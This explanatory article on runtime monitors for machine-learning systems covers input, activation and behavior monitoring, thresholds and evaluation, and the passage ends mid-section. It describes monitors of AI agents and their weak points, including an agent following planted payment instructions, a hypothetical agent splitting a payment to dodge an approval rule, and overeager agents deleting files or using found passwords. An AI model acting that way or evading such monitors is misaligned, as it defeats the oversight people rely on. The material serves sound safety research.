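# Should runtime monitors watch what a model perceives or what it does?

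## What can a runtime monitor watch, and what happens after an alarm?

A runtime monitor watches an AI model while the model is in use and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Researchers have built such monitors for image classifiers, aircraft that find the runway by camera, robots, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. The idea comes from older safety engineering. For example, a factory robot can carry a small independent checker that stops the robot when the nearest obstacle its laser senses is no farther away than its braking distance. Nobody can write such a simple rule for detecting that a camera model has just missed a pedestrian, so monitors for neural networks rely on statistics, other neural networks, or rules about what the model may do.

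Engineers disagree about whether a runtime monitor should check a model's inputs, its internal computations, or what it writes and does. Much of the research has focused on detecting inputs unlike the training data, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024).

Testing before release is not enough. Ferreira and colleagues give several reasons for this in models that interpret camera images. The model learned from examples, so there is no full specification to test it against, and its computations are hard to trace. There are far too many possible images to check every condition the model will meet. The model's confidence doesn't help much either, because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Software that reads email has the same problem with text, since nobody can list in advance the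 messages that strangers will send.

### From score to intervention

Very different kinds of monitors run the same loop. At each step, the monitor computes a suspicion score from what it watches and compares it with a threshold that its builders set in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers an intervention.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot monitor called Sentinel. The robot's control model plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the beginning and then plans again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. One part of Sentinel measures how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap and keeps a running total. The robot stops when the total passes a threshold.

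Stopping is only one possible intervention, and sometimes a bad one. Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of monitoring end with the alarm and don't address what the system should do next. A car could switch to a simpler controller, but it is hard to build one that works without the camera model. Handing over to a human driver is hazardous when there are only seconds to react, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

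Language-model agents allow gentler responses, because most of their actions can wait a moment. Claude Code is a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a separate classifier judges each potentially risky command before it runs. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and consults the user.

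The value of asking a person to decide after an alarm depends on how often they are asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company ran with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused an agent's commands one by one. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake. The decline within a session still looks like fatigue, which is a reason to send people a few well-chosen alarms instead of a steady stream.

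### Three places to look

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email and pay its bills. An invoice arrives, and the agent processes it, perhaps writes out some reasoning, and issues a payment command. A monitor could watch this process at any of three points.

An input monitor examines the email. It might flag messages that differ from the model's training data, regardless of what the model does with them. This is called input-novelty detection, and inputs from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An input monitor can also search for specific content, such as text written to give the agent orders. In Anthropic's auto mode, a detector scans files, web pages and other material before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when the content looks like an attempt to take control. Input monitors can act before the model processes the input, but they have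 to predict how the model will interpret it.

An activation monitor reads the activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Activation anomaly detection flags activations that are unusual compared with those recorded on trusted cases, such as a thousand invoices that the agent paid correctly. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the model intends harm.

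A behavior monitor checks what the model does. For the payment agent, it might hold any transfer to a bank account not in the company's records. Anthropic's command classifier is also a behavior monitor. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. The classifier also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read. If a file instructs the agent to upload the user's passwords to some address, the classifier can still flag the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

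The model computes its activations from the input and its actions from the activations. If $x$ is the email, the activations are $h = f(x)$ and the payment is $a = g(h)$, ignoring the random choices a language model makes when it picks words. Each step can discard information about the world. Two different emails may lead to the same transfer of €400 to the same account, and a monitor that sees only the transfer cannot tell which email prompted it. Each step also shows more of what the model does with the input. The email contains everything the agent received, including any hidden instruction, but it doesn't show whether the agent will obey. To predict this from the email alone, a monitor would have to predict the results of $f$ and $g$, which comes close to running a copy of the model.

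Ferreira and colleagues describe the same gradient inside the network, where early layers hold the detail of the raw data, later layers hold its interpretation, and the output is less detailed still. Because activations mix data with interpretation, an alarm based on them is hard to interpret. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a camera system that finds the runway during landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They argue that unusual activations may come from an unusual image or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. They therefore reserve the name "OOD monitoring" for methods that look at input data alone.

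Many language models write out a chain of thought before they act. This text counts as behavior because the model produces it, even though it may describe what the model perceives or plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that follow planted instructions often say so in their reasoning, and quotes the line "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An input monitor could have seen the website and an action monitor could have seen the transfer, while the written reasoning connects the two.

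A language model also uses this text, reading its earlier reasoning as it continues. Korbak and colleagues argue that with current designs, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. They also say the record is incomplete, since some reasoning can stay in the activations.

How much a behavior monitor can detect depends on which outputs it reads. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the chain of thought did better than monitors given only actions. A monitor that reads only the final answer misses much of what the reasoning reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models on questions that came with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence, the answer showed no sign of it. In some other cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned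 the hint.

### Four situations that test a monitor

A monitor that handles one kind of trouble well may be blind to another. Four situations matter most for the choice between watching perception and watching behavior, and the payment agent could plausibly meet all of them:

- Benign novelty is an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly. A new supplier sends an invoice in Portuguese, in a layout the agent has never met, and the agent pays the right sum to the right account.
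- An error on a familiar input needs no strangeness at all. The electricity bill looks the same as every month, and this time the agent pays last year's total instead of the amount due.
- An adversarial input is one that someone has built to make a model err or misbehave. An email contains a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to send the money to a different account.
- Deliberate misbehavior means that a model pursues something its developers or users did not want although it has the information and ability to do otherwise. An ordinary invoice for €8,000 arrives. The agent knows that payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval, and it splits the sum in two to get around the rule.

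Some dangerous actions fall somewhere between an error and deliberate misbehavior. One example is what Anthropic calls "overeager" behavior, in which its agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic separates this from honest mistakes, hijacking by planted instructions, and a model with goals of its own. An overeager agent might delete files that were in its way, or use a password it happened to find. The split payment could also fall in between, if the agent only wanted the supplier paid on time.

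Adversarial inputs can also resemble familiar ones. An attacker can alter an ordinary image so slightly that people see no difference, which is why Dario and colleagues class such attacks with errors on familiar data. A forged invoice may look more like the company's usual mail than the honest invoice from Portugal does. How well unfamiliarity predicts failure is an empirical question.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

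Comparing monitors takes counts. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor for a surgical robot that practises tasks such as picking up a needle or inserting a shunt. Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera picture should change over the next moments, given the movements the robot has commanded, and its score rises when the picture changes in some other way. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the results on 400 test runs were these:

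| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 306 | 14 | 320 |
| Successful runs | 2 | 78 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 306 of 320, or 95.6%. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a failure in which it raises one, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. An alarm in a failed run counted as a detection only if it came at or after the moment the failure began. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common failures are. In this test, four out of five runs failed, most because the researchers had interfered. Where failures are rare, false alarms would be a much larger share of all alarms, even if both rates stayed the same.

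A stricter monitor catches more and also interrupts more. Anthropic reports this tradeoff in its two-stage command classifier. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless commands and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged, which lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real cases.

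AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two bad payments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good payments score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad payment scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that the threshold may still be hard to find.

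### Setting the threshold from trusted runs

Failures are scarce and varied, so builders often have few or none to tune a threshold on. They can use trusted runs instead. For the payment agent, the company would collect past sessions that went well, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that about 5% of the trusted sessions would have raised an alarm. It would use the highest score because a single alarm is enough to interrupt a session.

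Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns this recipe into a guarantee. Huang and colleagues sort the peak scores of $N$ successful runs from lowest to highest and take as their threshold the one at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. They used 19 runs and a rate of 5%, and since $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. The reason it works is short. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It raises an alarm only if it ranks first, and the chance of that is at most one in twenty. The choice of $\alpha$ is a matter of taste: *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile, which accepts roughly twice as many false alarms.

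The guarantee covers only false alarms, not detection. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of trusted runs, so an unlucky set of 19 can give a higher false alarm rate. Finally, it applies to each camera separately, so a robot that stops when either of two monitors fires could have false alarms in up to 10% of its successful runs.

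The condition that new runs resemble the old ones is harder to meet. Technically, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges that changed surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors tend to break this condition. For the payment agent, a batch of new foreign suppliers could be enough to break it. This would directly affect an input-novelty monitor, because its score is meant to rise on unfamiliar mail whether or not the agent handles it well. A monitor on payments would be affected only if the payments changed too.

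Thresholds also get worse at catching errors when nobody foresaw the threat. Dang and colleagues tested 24 monitors on image classifiers against nine threats, including unknown kinds of object, blurred pictures and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the same threat they were tested against, which is impossible for a threat nobody foresaw. Adding examples of other threats did not reliably make up for this, and the researchers recommend tuning on ordinary data alone when the threat is unknown. They also tested the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. This gave fewer false alarms than a threshold chosen to balance false alarms against missed errors, but it missed more of the classifier's errors.

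## Does an unfamiliar input mean the model will fail?

Builders can fit an input-novelty detector to ordinary data, without examples of failure. But they have to assume that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Image classifiers tend to become less accurate as pictures differ more from the training data. The assumption is much less reliable for any single input, because models get many unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

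### Measuring unfamiliarity from the input alone

The simplest detectors reduce an image to a few numbers. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network on the drone looks for people on the landing pad, and the monitor computes four properties of each camera image:

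- Brightness is the average pixel value after conversion to grey. A very low value suggests underexposure and a very high one overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colors, which drops in haze.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the possible shades of grey, and stands in for contrast.
- The edge value is the share of pixels where the shade changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Blur lowers it.

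The entropy formula is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. An image in one uniform shade has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses all 256 shades equally often has the maximum of 8 bits. The monitor rescales all four properties to run from 0 to 1.

Torens and colleagues compute these numbers for every training image and fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each property. They set limits at chosen quantiles, beyond which there are too few training images to justify trusting the network. Dario and colleagues use the same four properties for their runway camera and flag an image if any one property falls outside its range. If each limit excludes 1% of ordinary images, the figure they give as an example, the four limits can exclude up to 4%. A joint score over all four properties can catch odd combinations, such as a fairly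 bright image with rather few edges, where neither value is extreme by itself.

For the last of twelve test flights, the drone team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the ordinary flights used for comparison. Any limit between those values would have separated the taped flight from the ordinary ones. The test showed that a monitor could detect the blur, but it didn't measure how many people the network missed because of it.

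These properties describe how a picture looks and carry almost no information about what it shows. Turning a photograph upside down changes none of the four numbers, but a network trained only on upright pictures may do badly on the upside-down version.

An autoencoder takes in more of the picture. It is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Its builders train it on ordinary data and use the reconstruction error as a novelty score:

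$$L(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2,$$

where $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, and $n$ is the number of values in each. The hope is that the network will rebuild the kind of thing it has practised on and make a mess of anything else.

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that an autoencoder can rebuild an input perfectly even when it is far from all the training data. In their simplest case, the training data lie on a diagonal line, at points such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder can store each point as one number and rebuild it exactly. It can do the same for (1000, 1000), so that point has no rebuilding error and gets a novelty score of zero. The point (0.6, 0.5) is right next to the training data, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0.55, 0.55) and gives it a higher score, 0.0025.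 The proof covers linear autoencoders with any number of dimensions. Bouman and Heskes also found the same kind of failure in experiments with non-linear autoencoders, on tables of numbers and on real images.

A monitor could instead estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that an improbable input is not the same as an input from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ comes from another source depend on the ratio

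$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{other source})}{p(x \mid \text{training source})},$$

and training data say nothing about the top half. In one of their examples, ordinary values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and foreign values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a perfect model of the ordinary data treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, although foreign values almost never fall near −2. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A cruder monitor that treats larger values as more suspicious reaches 0.92. Nobody could know to prefer the cruder one without knowing where the foreign values lie. The problem also appeared with real pictures: among models trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at spotting images of other things.

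### New content and changed conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because its content is new or because the conditions have changed. Researchers call new content a semantic shift, such as a picture of an airplane given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. A photo of a cat in fog is an example of a covariate shift, where the conditions have changed but the right answer is still "cat".

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about every airplane, so an alarm on new content is never a false one. When only the conditions change, a correct answer exists and the classifier may well give it. The simple image properties are suited to detecting changed conditions, where an alarm is less certain to mean an error. Dario and colleagues note that detecting new content takes methods complex enough to interpret what is in the picture.

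New content guarantees an error only if the model must choose from a fixed list of answers. Open-ended models like the payment agent have no such list, so even new content need not cause an error. For example, the agent can handle the Portuguese invoice correctly.

### The in-distribution domain and the model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned this mismatch into a pair of definitions. The in-distribution domain, $D_{ID}$, contains all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope contains all inputs that a particular model $f$ gets right:

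$$D_f = \{x : f(x) \text{ is correct}\}.$$

An ideal novelty detector flags every input outside $D_{ID}$, while an ideal error detector flags every input outside the model scope, $D_f$. The set $D_{ID}$ depends only on the task and the training data, but $D_f$ also depends on the model. If engineers train a better network on the same images, $D_f$ grows, but the ideal novelty detector still flags the same inputs.

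Because the model generalizes, some inputs outside the training distribution are still inside the model scope. Rejecting them makes the system less available without making it safer. Other inputs are inside the training distribution but outside the model scope, such as the electricity bill whose total the payment agent misreads. A perfect novelty detector would let that bill through. Such errors occur even on training data, as when one of the classifiers in the 2022 paper misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

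Guérin and colleagues also argue that the training distribution has no clear boundary. They gradually brightened images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, then 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Any cutoff for when the images leave the training distribution would be arbitrary, and the classifier still gets most images right at a factor of 2.

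Human labels can't settle which images are in or out of distribution, because images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a network. Even ordinary test images are a doubtful case. According to earlier work the paper cites, new examples of high-dimensional data such as images almost never fall geometrically between the training examples, so a model almost always has to extrapolate. Strictly, only the training images are certain to be in distribution.

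One could define a set of images as out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it drops below some chosen level. This is unambiguous once someone has chosen the level, but it describes whole sets, so it doesn't determine what a monitor should do with the next image. It also makes the definition depend on the model, when it was supposed to be about the data. The researchers want to judge monitors on whether the model is right about a labelled image, because that is much simpler to check.

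### What a perfect novelty detector would catch

The brightness figures let us calculate how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 images brightened by a factor of 2. It makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the bright images, 259 in all. A detector that flags every bright image and no original catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%. It also rejects 804 correct answers, so about four in five of its alarms don't correspond to an error.

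The same calculation for stronger brightening gives the following results, again with 1,000 images of each kind:

| Brightness factor | Errors in total | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 259 | 196 (76%) | 804 |
| 3 | 511 | 448 (88%) | 552 |
| 4 | 684 | 621 (91%) | 379 |

The detector does its own task perfectly in every row, so it becomes more useful for detecting errors only because the classifier gets worse.

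Guérin and colleagues ran this test on a larger scale. They treated three image collections as familiar and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with changed conditions (brightening, blur and pixelation), and three with deliberate attacks. Testing two network designs on each of the 27 resulting datasets gave 54 scenarios. They knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector.

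Even on new classes, which should have been the easy case because the classifier is wrong about every such image, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images. Under changed conditions and attacks, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers compared how well six real monitors spotted unfamiliar images and how well they spotted errors across the 54 scenarios. The rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at spotting unfamiliar images. A team that chooses a monitor from a novelty benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. All six monitors read the classifier's activations or outputs, so these results don't show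 how brightness limits or autoencoders would rank.

The exact percentages won't carry over to other systems, because the images were small, the classifiers were modest, and each unfamiliar set came from a single source. But novelty would still be an imperfect predictor of error for any model except one that is always right on familiar inputs and always wrong on unfamiliar ones.

### Later work on image classifiers

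*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns models that combine several kinds of input, cites recent studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that a classifier needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs and its own mistakes, and that researchers should measure the two abilities together. Their system accepts an answer only if one score marks the input as familiar enough and a second marks the classifier as confident enough. They compare two versions of the same small classifier, one with standard training and one trained with a method called CutMix. The CutMix version was better at telling handwritten digits from the everyday photographs it had trained on, but worse at recognizing which of its own answers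 to ordinary photographs were wrong. A team that tested only novelty detection would have chosen the CutMix version, even though it was less reliable on ordinary images.

In the wider tests, adding a novelty score to a confidence score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but added little when they were similar. This may limit the novelty score's value, because a simple check might also catch the very different images. The novelty scores came from the classifier, not from the raw image. The evaluation also counts every accepted unfamiliar image as a failure. This is fair when the image shows a new class, but a model that correctly classifies a familiar object in fog gets no credit.

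### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, because the training text is enormous and developers usually don't publish it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers then insert typing errors, which they can safely call unfamiliar. This method doesn't work for a model trained on much of the internet.

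The usual substitute is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this substitute on OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Perplexity was closely related to how often short word sequences from a statement occurred in the training text. It therefore seems a reasonable measure of familiarity, though it is less independent of the model than brightness is, because computing it means running a language model over the input.

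*LPDS* (2026) tested how well several scores predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, would answer a problem correctly. The problem sets included reworked school mathematics questions. Scores based on distance from a reference set predicted errors well, but scores computed from the problem alone generally predicted them less well than scores computed from the model's response. This is what one would expect if the model can handle two equally familiar problems differently, and only the response shows how it handled each one.

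*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity mostly performed better. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, which the paper attributes to the model's growing confidence. The study compared versions of a model, not individual prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a runtime monitor would work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a fixed link between perplexity and accuracy when the data change.

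Input-only prediction can work when the score targets a known weakness. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) studies sentences that models tend to misread from the start, such as those with idioms or figurative language. Its method measures how surprising each token is and how the surprise is spread over the sentence. The method needs neither the model's answer nor its activations, and it predicted errors better than standard baselines on five datasets. For larger models, focusing on the stretch of text that might cause trouble helped, while for smaller ones the pattern over the whole sentence was more useful. Idioms like "spill the beans" are common and not unfamiliar text. The method seems to do well because it looks for signs of misreading, a narrower target than unfamiliarity.

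Unfamiliarity is also only one source of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists it beside problems that are too hard to compute and false statements in the training data. Its example of an unusual prompt is a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong. A familiarity score doesn't detect the other two causes. A request to factor a 300-digit number is worded just like a request to factor a small one. When the training data is false, familiarity can even make an error more likely, because a model may repeat a myth that it has learned from thousands of web pages.

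### The case for caution

Novelty detection is still useful to a team that doesn't know how its system will fail. Unlike a probe, it needs no examples of the failure, though activation anomaly detection doesn't either. It can also act earlier than a monitor on payments, which has to wait for the agent to propose one. The company could hold the Portuguese invoice for a human to read before the agent starts processing it.

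The brightness example counts 804 rejected answers as false alarms, but we know they were correct only because someone had labelled the bright images and tested the classifier on them. An engineer who hasn't run that test doesn't know whether accuracy is 80% or 38%. It is then sensible to reject the bright images, and the engineer can widen the limits once the test results are in. The objection to novelty detection is strongest when people keep rejecting inputs they could have tested.

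Dario and colleagues defend this kind of precaution for runway cameras, even though their novelty monitor rejected many correct detections along with the errors. They argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable because badly degraded images are rare in practice. Rarity does reduce the number of correct detections lost, but it also reduces the number of errors caught. If only 100 of the 2,000 images in the brightness example were bright, the perfect detector would reject about 80 correct answers and catch about 20 of 139 errors, or 14%, because most of the errors would come from ordinary images.

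Precaution works better when engineers choose limits they have reason to connect with failure. Torens and colleagues gave their drone planned ranges for altitude, speed and camera angle, all of which affect how people appear in the picture. Over 587 hand-labelled images from all the flights, 74% of the network's detections were real and it found 51% of the people. When the researchers excluded images taken outside the planned ranges, these figures rose to 96% and 87%, so leaving the intended conditions was associated with failure in this case. The departures were large, since the team had deliberately flown at 80 meters and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

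For milder changes, it may be better to make the model handle the input than to have a monitor reject it. A hospital would usually prefer a model that can read scans from a new machine to one that flags all of them. But improving a model's ability to detect new content can make it worse at handling changed conditions. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a common way to improve detection, which is to train a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unusual images. The training improved detection of most kinds of new content but reduced accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%.

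Under the European aviation guidance that Torens and colleagues discuss, developers should build systems that can check whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which performance is guaranteed. Developers should also provide checks on the outputs and on the system's confidence in them.

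## What do a model's activations show that its input does not?

When the payment agent misreads its usual electricity bill, an input monitor has nothing unusual to flag. The agent's activations might still differ from those of other months, because they depend on how the agent read the bill as well as on the bill itself. Activation anomaly detection is meant to catch such differences using only activations recorded on cases that went well.

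### Distance from trusted cases

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a widely used version of the method for image classifiers. The builder runs the finished network on trusted cases and records the activations of one layer, often the last one before the output. Each case gives a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The builder then computes the mean of these points, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each neuron varies and which neurons rise and fall together. A new case with activations $h$ gets the score

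$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

known as the squared Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. On trusted payments both average 5 with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 1.6\,d_1 d_2}{0.36},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two neurons' departures from 5. A payment with activations (7, 7) scores 4.4, and one with activations (6, 4) scores 10. The second payment is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance, 1.4 against 2.8, but its neurons have moved in opposite directions, which they rarely do on trusted payments. If the trusted points follow a bell curve, about 5% of them score above 6. A threshold of 6 would let the first payment through and stop the second.

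Lee and colleagues compute a classifier's mean activations for each class and score an image by the distance from its activations to the nearest mean. They tested this on a network that sorts photographs into ten everyday classes, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the distance score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the network's own confidence. The distance score's detection rate rose to 96.4% when they also adjusted each image slightly before scoring it and combined the distances from several layers. Early layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the final layer.

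### Box limits and stored patterns

A simpler method records only the range of each neuron's activations. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run a classifier on its training images and, for each class, record the lowest and highest value of each neuron across the images classified correctly. These limits form a box. In their worked example, with two neurons, the training images of one class give the points (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network later assigns an image with activations of (0.10, 0.30) to this class, the monitor rejects the answer because 0.10 is outside the first neuron's range.

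A box doesn't capture how neurons vary together. If trusted payments range from 2.5 to 7.5 on both neurons in the earlier example, the odd payment at (6, 4) is well inside the box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point's being inside the box proves little. To leave less empty space, they group the points of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. A box can also be too tight, especially with little training data, and reject sound cases just outside it. For traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10%. The check takes less than a millisecond per image, even when it covers several layers.

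The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records which neurons are on, ignoring the size of each activation. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, so each neuron is either on or off. The monitor stores the on/off patterns from all correctly classified training images. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons. For example, if the only stored pattern is 10110, the new pattern 10011 differs from it in two places, so it would pass with a tolerance of two but not with a tolerance of one. Storing patterns can take far more memory than storing a box, which needs just two limits per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried the pattern method on a layer of 84 neurons.

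The tolerance works like any other threshold. On handwritten digits, the percentages that Cheng and colleagues report work out as follows for 10,000 images, of which the classifier got 119 wrong:

| Neurons allowed to differ | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

With a tolerance of two, an alarm is much more likely to indicate a real error than with none, but the monitor misses five errors in six. Cheng and colleagues also built a monitor for stop signs. As they raised the tolerance from zero to three, the share of images it flagged fell from 32.9% to 4.6%, and the share of alarms that were on real errors rose from 10% to 54.5%. These percentages fit a set of only 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 alarms at a tolerance of zero and 6 among 11 at three, so the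 54.5% is a rough figure.

### What an unusual activation means

An alarm on activations is ambiguous because either a strange email or a strange reading of an ordinary one can trigger it. Dario and colleagues therefore class all methods that read activations as error detection, including the many whose inventors presented them as novelty detectors. Builders should therefore fit such a monitor on cases the model got right and judge it by whether it flags wrong answers. Dario and colleagues did so for their runway camera, drawing boxes around the activations from correct detections only.

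The ambiguity matters little if the only response to an alarm is to hold the payment for review, but it matters more to a developer who has to decide what to repair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a car maker could treat frequent unseen activation patterns as a sign that road conditions have drifted away from the training data. The same alarms could also come from ordinary scenes that the network handles oddly, and someone would have to look at the pictures to find out which explanation is right.

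Methods described as error detectors may not detect errors well. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that methods based on internal features were better than confidence scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting failures. One plausible reason is that a distance score reflects anything unusual in the activations, including features that don't affect the answer. A scan with an odd border might get a high score even though the network classifies the tissue correctly.

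Li, Lu and colleagues measured a related problem in novelty detection. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set made the score worse on others.

### Checking for the features a prediction needs

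If the problem is that most directions don't matter, a builder could start from the ones the model is known to use. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They base their aim on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for machine learning in aviation, which they read as setting three targets for monitoring during operation: the model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. They argue that engineers have workable methods for the first two but not for the third. The guidance is still changing, and EASA (2026) lists a further version as a proposal.

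Their network takes a picture of a runway and estimates where four keypoints, such as the runway's corners, lie in it. A landing system can work out the aircraft's position from these points. The picture is often taken from kilometers away, and an error of more than two pixels can put the position off by hundreds of meters.

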